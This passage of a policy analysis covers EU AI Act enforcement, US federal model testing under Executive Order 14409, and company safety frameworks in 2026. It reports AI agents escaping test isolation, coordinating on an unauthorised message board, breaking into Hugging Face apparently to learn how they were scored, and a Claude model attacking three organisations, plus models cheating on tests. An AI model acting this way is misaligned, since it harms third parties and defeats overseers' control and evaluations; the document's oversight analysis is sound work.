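The objection will become stronger if the threshold stays where it is. The Act's text as amended in July 2026 still sets the presumption at 10²⁵ operations. If hundreds of models pass that level, as the chairs feared, companies far behind the frontier could face duties that the drafters designed for its leaders. The Commission can prevent this by raising the threshold, without reopening the Act or the Code.

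### Law without a legislature

Thirteen appointed experts wrote the Code, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states voted on it. It still has more influence than an ordinary voluntary document. *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, calls it the "default and straightforward" way for developers to show compliance. The regulator uses the Code as its guide to enforcement, so companies may find it risky to ignore, and in that sense it is close to law.

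Defenders can answer that elected legislators provided for such codes in Article 56 and required public bodies to check them. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, must assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Both the Commission and the Board found this one adequate. Their approval allows signatories to rely on the code but does not make it binding.

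The original wording of Article 56, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's site, allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the Union. The Digital Omnibus removed that power. This weakened the Commission, but it also strengthened the argument that the Code is voluntary, because officials would now need a new law to give the experts' work a higher legal status.

Under *Article 56*, as published on rgpd.com, the Commission could also have imposed its own common rules if no code had been finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office had judged the code inadequate. Representatives of the member states would have voted on those rules. This gave developers a reason to cooperate with the drafters, since rules written by officials might have been less flexible. The threat is much weaker now that the Commission has accepted the Code, although the AI Office must keep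 monitoring whether the Code achieves its objectives.

The democratic objection is strongest on acceptable risk, because that decision was left to developers, who have a commercial interest in the answer and cannot be voted out. The AI Office can challenge a developer's judgement afterwards, but it would have to argue that the risk was too high under a law that does not define acceptable risk.

### Powers since August 2026

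The duties in Articles 53 and 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand information and access to models, and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines are capped at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% cap applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving false information or refusing access to a model, so it can punish a company without first settling what counts as acceptable risk.

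The AI Office has few people for the work. In 2026, before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Code's chairs had wanted far more, and they warned that staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

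The AI Office's first serious test came from incidents during developers' own testing of their models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The models were undergoing cybersecurity evaluations and got in through a previously unknown software flaw, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

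Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

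On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. But a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, there was no public sign that the Commission had opened either case.

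The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes unreleased research models, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 2(8) also puts them outside the Act's scope. In October, legal experts questioned whether the Commission had authority over the incidents, because both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources took the opposing view that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

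The text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use, and the word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Article 2(8) also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, and an attack on another company's computers happens in real-world conditions. But the legislators seem to have had planned trials in mind, rather than tests that escaped from a laboratory. Much may depend on which models were involved. The exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market, so a company testing a model it already sold in Europe would have a harder time relying on it.

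The timing of the Hugging Face break-in may also make it harder for the Commission to punish. The break-in came to light in July, when Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission may find it easier to punish failures that continued after 2 August, when its power to fine began, or misleading answers to its requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a Code that goes further than their reading of the Act. Signatories promise to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release. The security measures include sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments meant to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems. The Commission can use these promises as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, but the promises cannot extend the Act. If the exemption covers the tests, a company could have violated the Code without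 breaking the law. In that case, only the legislators could bring such testing under public supervision.

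## US federal testing by CAISI and the 2026 executive order

Since 2024, US officials have had agreements to test frontier models before release, but only with the developers' consent. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, keeps the testing voluntary and lets the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decide which models to cover. The White House finished the detailed rules in August but did not publish them.

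### From guidelines to testing

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and guidelines but does not regulate AI. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use any kind of AI. The guide has four functions: govern (assign responsibility for risk), map (work out where a system could cause harm), measure (test for that harm) and manage (decide what to do about it). NIST does not check whether anyone follows the guide, and each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. Developers also set their own limits under the EU's Code of Practice, but they must justify those limits to a regulator.

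After Biden's executive order of October 2023, the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The memoranda gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing their risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

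In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the main job stayed much the same, as FedScoop, a government technology news site, noted at the time. The mandate shifted towards national security and foreign models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks the office should concentrate on. The office's duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An office that defends American developers abroad may be reluctant to publish bad results about their models.

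On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered that the term "super intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. CAISI therefore became CAISSI but gained no new powers.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering evaluations before release and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Five leading developers had now agreed to federal testing, though no law required it.

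### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation begins when a developer gives CAISI access to a model. Under the May agreements, the developer may supply a version with some or all of its safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This matters because a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens would do badly on a biology test even if it was capable of answering correctly.

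Testing a model takes more than running a fixed set of questions once, according to a study of CAISI's budget by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. A model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps, so testers have to try different scaffolding to find the most effective. They also have to go through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because it may have solved a problem only by trying every possible answer, or failed because the question was faulty. Models can also cheat on tests, a problem CAISI has discussed on its research blog.

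CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations. For classified work, it coordinates with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with intelligence agencies. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons jointly with departments that have the relevant specialists.

CAISI cannot demand access to a model, order a developer to fix a fault, delay a release or fine anyone. Its mandate does not include setting a pass mark, so the developer decides what to do about a poor result. CAISI can test some Chinese models more freely than unreleased American ones. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI could assess it without the company's permission.

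### Why the White House changed course

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress the National Policy Framework for AI, which recommended that Congress support industry-led standards and not create a new rulemaking body. This went further than the 1995 law on standards, because no federal agency had the authority to decide how safe frontier models had to be.

That spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. IFP describes a hurried response in which the White House assembled a task force from several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.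 IFP was arguing for a larger CAISI budget and had reason to stress the government's lack of preparation. But CISA's lack of access still matters, because a company had decided who could use the model for defence and had not included the responsible agency.

Officials then disagreed about how far to go. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes months of infighting and a three-way turf battle. A draft order in May allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness.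 The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

The 30-day limit was a political compromise, but it may be long enough for most tests, since it is close to the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests. It could be too short if testers find something unexpected, because the order does not provide for an extension.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers model testing. It gave three departments 60 days to design the system: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through CISA. They had to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. CAISI, which already had testing agreements with five developers, does not appear in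 the order.

The departments must develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others in the Department of War. The order names NIST as a consultant on designing the system but not on this decision.

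The NSA's test should indicate danger better than the computing thresholds in Biden's order and the AI Act, because it measures what a model can do. But a developer can calculate its own training computation, while it must rely on the government for the result of a classified test.

Developers can therefore ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". They can also help choose those partners, which get early access so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public would normally get the model after the partners do.

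Developers may decline all of this. The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". However, Breaking Defense (2026), a military news site, pointed out that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. The NSA can presumably test any model it can obtain, but the order gives it no power to seize unreleased models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how much new machinery it creates.

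The order does not define an acceptable level of risk. Calling a model "covered" means that the government would like to examine it, not that it is too dangerous to release. If officials found that a model could break into a bank's computer systems, the developer could still release it the next day without violating the order. Section 3 is also limited to cyber capabilities, so a model that greatly helped someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

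The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It requires CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures could reduce harm even if a developer refuses testing, because they help potential victims defend themselves.

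The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the system would miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined "covered" too narrowly or if the review was too short. It also notes that agencies have to pay for the work from existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse. It adds that hackers could target the collected details of unreleased models.

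In June the Commerce Department used a more forceful tool than the order, an export-control directive that effectively made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, according to *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian digest of American press reports. The department lifted the ban by the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans. Here a federal official did decide whether a risk was acceptable, but without a published standard that other companies could follow. The episode also makes the testing less voluntary than it looks, because a company may agree more readily to a 30-day review after seeing a competitor lose its best products for most of a month.

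### A framework that few developers have read

In July, officials negotiated with companies over benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad, Stan reported, citing the *Financial Times*. On 4 August 2026 the White House presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, and those present agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish it, and CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still unpublished more than a month later.

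Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security. One of Nolan's sources said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. Officials from several agencies then review them in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who has access.

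During the review, the company's employees would reportedly have only limited access to the model. If so, the framework could reduce the dangers of unreleased models, which European law may not cover. But the restriction begins only when a model is almost finished, and an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face can happen earlier.

Smaller developers complain that they do not know the rules. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and others cannot tell whether their models are covered or how to become a trusted partner. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, and even their developers are unsure whether they could submit one. Exclusion spares these developers a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The framework apparently also omits the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials,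 although CAISI can test those without an agreement.

No company can be fined for breaking a voluntary framework, so the immediate harm to small developers is commercial. A bank choosing between two equally safe models might reasonably prefer the one that federal officials had examined. Only the large companies had a chance to object to terms they disliked. A private committee that worked this way would fail the White House's own tests of openness, balance and a right of appeal.

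Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, predicted a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than Biden's policy. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to put oversight under civilian control, argued that the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

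### When secrecy is justified

There are good reasons to keep parts of a safety test secret. A test of hacking ability may include working attacks on software that companies still use, and a detailed report of the results could show criminals which model to use and how to prompt it. Publishing the questions would also make the test less reliable, because developers could train their models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. The NSA's threshold could also reveal which kinds of attack the agency considers difficult, and a foreign intelligence service might learn something about the agency's own methods from that.

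Companies also need some confidentiality. Testing is voluntary, and they are unlikely to hand over an unreleased model if competitors might learn how it works. The order therefore requires protections for intellectual property and against leaks by insiders.

These arguments justify hiding test questions, some results and perhaps the exact threshold, but they are much weaker for the rest of the framework. A criminal gains nothing from knowing who reviews a model, how long the review takes, whether open-weight models qualify or how a company can challenge a decision. The order classifies only the benchmarking process and does not require the voluntary framework to be secret. In Europe, anyone can read the Code of Practice, but the reports that developers send to the AI Office remain largely confidential. The United States could likewise publish its framework and keep dangerous results secret.

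Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to detect. The NSA could set its threshold too high and miss dangerous models, or too low and waste time on harmless ones. Outside researchers cannot point out either error if they do not know the test or its results. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could help, but officials decide when that is.

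### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes two changes that would keep the tests classified. The first addresses the NSA director's power both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The assessors would review the evaluations, but federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu bases this proposal on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

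The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Liu concedes that another layer of assessment would take time and resources but considers the burden manageable.

The plan would make the tests more independent of the companies than of the government. Several of the centres rely for much of their work on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so their assessors might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark was poor. The centres could still catch technical errors, which are Liu's main concern, but someone outside the department would be better placed to judge whether the NSA had set the right threshold.

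Liu's second proposal is that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function, so a water company or a small bank could see whether it qualified for early access. This would be easier to carry out than the first proposal and would answer part of the complaint about favouritism. A small developer could not use the criteria to find out whether its own model was covered, because that would still depend on the classified threshold.

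### Can the government do the work?

Liu's proposals assume that NIST can take on more work. CAISI received $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion for 2026, according to a letter from House members (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). IFP puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million, including a share of a loan from a federal technology fund, and estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing. The EU's AI Office has 40 people working on AI safety.

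IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, but prepared that figure before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out. IFP campaigns for more funding, but its larger estimate is close to what Britain spends. CAISI's $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News.

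Members of both parties have supported more money for CAISI. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, offered an amendment to raise its funding to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the office would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. IFP notes that NIST could move some money from its other laboratories without waiting for Congress. These sums are small for the federal government, so the shortage looks like a choice.

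IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could help NIST. Industry money might pay for fellowships that CAISI cannot afford. But if AI developers became important donors, CAISI would have a reason to avoid offending the companies whose models it tests. IFP intends the foundation to supplement public funding, and Congress would still have to pay for core work such as evaluations.

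CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns left as director in April 2026 after less than a week, reportedly because the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, his former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over temporarily. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

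The case of Burns illustrates a difficulty in hiring experts. If a past job at a leading AI company can disqualify a director, the government has fewer qualified people to choose from. A former employee does have a conflict of interest, but officials could manage it by keeping that person out of decisions about the company.

CAISI has also become less independent of the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters say being closer to the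 president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

Outsiders have little way to judge which side is right, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had stopped. Publication was one of CAISI's few sources of influence, since a developer that can ignore private advice may still care about a critical report its customers can read.

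Other parts of the government may have the skill to test models despite CAISI's troubles. The NSA has long experience attacking and defending computers, and the order assigns it the cyber tests. It has no comparable reputation in biology, and the order does not assign it tests for biological risks. CISA has a large role in protecting hospitals and banks, but the president proposed cutting its 2027 budget by about $707 million, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026).

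It is also unclear who is in charge. In October, Trump announced a four-member Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal work on AI (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026). A developer might now deal with CAISI on its testing agreement, the NSA on whether its model is covered, the Commerce Department on export controls and the White House on the voluntary framework. None of them has published a level of risk at which a developer should hold a model back. In September, the president had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, which left them to decide when to hold a model back.

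## Company safety frameworks and the September 2026 White House commitment

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted 12 companies with their own safety frameworks in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In September 2026, leaders of those six companies signed an agreement with President Trump that calls for outside auditors and board oversight but sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

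### How a framework works

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write similar frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

A framework starts from a capability threshold, the ability that would make a model seriously dangerous. The developer's staff then test for that ability. For biological weapons, they may give the model laboratory problems to solve, or compare how well novices plan an experiment with and without its help. Such tests can miss abilities that users discover later, so developers often add safeguards before a model has clearly reached the threshold. These safeguards are mostly meant to stop customers from misusing the model and outsiders from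 stealing it.

Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, so it released the model with filters that block answers about such weapons and with stronger protection for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two months later OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause serious harm. Both companies added safeguards because of their own inconclusive tests, so a framework can restrain a developer even when no law does.

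### Three versions of one threshold

All three companies have a threshold for help with biological weapons, but they word it differently. Anthropic's threshold covers a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and then use them. Its example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets its "High" level at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares what novices can do with the model to what they could do with the tools available in 2021. If a developer instead compared each new model with the best one already on sale, each increase in danger could look small even as the total grew.

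Google DeepMind's September 2025 version refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and to help that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". This wording covers both what the model can do and how likely an attack is. It may be closer to what the public cares about, but it is harder to test, because no laboratory experiment can show how many people want to build a weapon.

None of these definitions contains a number, so the company's own staff decide whether a test result amounts to "significant" or "meaningful" help. xAI did set a numerical limit in its August 2025 framework. A model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. This limit is easier to check, but it measures how often the model refuses rather than how much it knows, and xAI also chooses the questions.

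A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI can release a model at the High level if it judges that the safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal committee decides whether the argument is good enough.

### Who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer have proposed changes to the framework. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock. At OpenAI, a group of employees advises on safeguards, senior managers decide, and a board committee can overrule them. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. None of the companies needs outside permission to loosen a rule, although the EU's Code of Practice and some American state laws now require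 large developers to have a framework and follow it.

The companies have used this freedom both to tighten and to loosen their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger in its framework. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announced the change and remained more protective than the competitor. In February 2025, Google DeepMind had warned that it might not follow its framework fully unless other developers adopted similar rules. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its security measures had to withstand.

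Anthropic loosened the most important rule in its safety framework in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed it to stop training more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. Under the new version, it would delay development only if it believed it was leading the field and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while its competitors pressed ahead.

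Other changes made the frameworks stricter. The same Anthropic rewrite introduced regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

The clauses about competitors show a weakness in self-set standards. If each company may relax its rules when another does, the least careful developer can lower the standard for the rest. A joint body could address this by setting one threshold for all companies.

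The developers already have such a body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical papers on how to test models and design thresholds, and helps run a research fund of more than $10 million. In March 2025 it announced that members had agreed to share information about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. This should help a company warn the others about a new way to misuse its model before criminals find it. But the Forum has not set a binding threshold for its members and does not check whether they follow their own frameworks. It would also have to be careful about competition law if rivals agreed to hold back products.

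### The promises of 2023

Developers had made promises at the White House before the 2026 agreement. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden. Nvidia and seven others joined them that September, and Apple did so in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to let independent experts help test models before release, protect unreleased weights, publish reports on their models' capabilities and limits, and develop ways to label AI-generated content.

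*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into detailed criteria and scored all 16 companies on what each had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

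The study measured disclosure, so a company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, but the low scores show how little the public can learn about whether a company has kept a promise.

A different problem with the Seoul promises emerged in 2025. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, weeks before it published a safety report on the model, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its word. Google maintained that it was honouring its commitments. They disagreed partly over whether a release Google had labelled experimental should count, and nobody had the authority to decide.

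### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's framework faced a harder test in July 2026, when the company was evaluating how well its agents could hack. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents were communicating on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

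A framework of this kind relies on tests to warn the company before a model can do damage, but in this case the damage happened during a test. Apart from protecting models against theft, OpenAI's 2025 framework mainly required safeguards before release, and it required them during development only for models at its highest level, "Critical". Because the rules were built around what customers might do with a finished product, they left a gap in protection against models that are dangerous before release.

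Better rules might not have been enough. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* had already reported that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a launch date.

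OpenAI changed its rules quickly, but only after its models had broken into another company. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said it now trained its most advanced models without live internet access and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, which addresses the gap in the earlier framework. These changes took about four months, whereas the European standards bodies needed more than three years to produce their first AI standard.

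### What the six companies signed

The break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta led to the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of 29 September 2026, which the White House also calls the Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

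The text fits on one page and begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points. Each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release, and that keep them from hacking into systems "in unintended ways"
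- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the staff and the auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The text leaves open whether legislators should eventually turn the four steps into law.

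The 2026 commitment covers less ground than the 2023 commitments, which also dealt with labelling AI content and research into social harms, but it is more specific about how a company should supervise itself. It also covers training, which OpenAI's framework had largely left out. A company that followed all four points would be more likely to catch a problem like the one at OpenAI, because staff who were worried about a test could tell an internal team and a board committee.

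The agreement doesn't say how dangerous a model must be before a company has to hold it back. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls worked as designed, even if the company had designed them to tolerate a high risk. None of the four points requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. The 2023 promises did include public reports, which gave Wang and colleagues material to score.

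Nobody has the job of enforcing the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). This arrangement seems unlikely to work unless the companies can see one another's audits, and the agreement gives them no right to see them.

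Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball points out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it has the most obvious route to punishing a developer that breaks a public promise.

### An auditor by New Year's Eve

Trump had talked of creating a board of about ten people to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He instead left the issue to the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Clayton. The force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the first deadlines, listed in full in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team,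 hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls.

The last date, also 31 January, is less firm because each company "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House text quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

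The deadlines give the agreement some substance, since reporters can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan notes, and they are due to start a month before the companies have minimum standards for them to check. An auditor could use that month to study the company. It might also help write the standards, in which case it would later be judging its own work.

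Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict. The agreement does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both claim to have kept the promise, one after a thorough audit and the other after a superficial one. Customers might also read a favourable report on a narrow assignment as approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and reports that state what the auditor did not examine. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited auditors, but the gap she describes is real. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year.

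In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that endorsed ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, after a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the principles as a guide to responsible, "human-centred" development. They are so general that compliance with them is even harder to audit than compliance with the White House agreement.

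### What METR found at Anthropic

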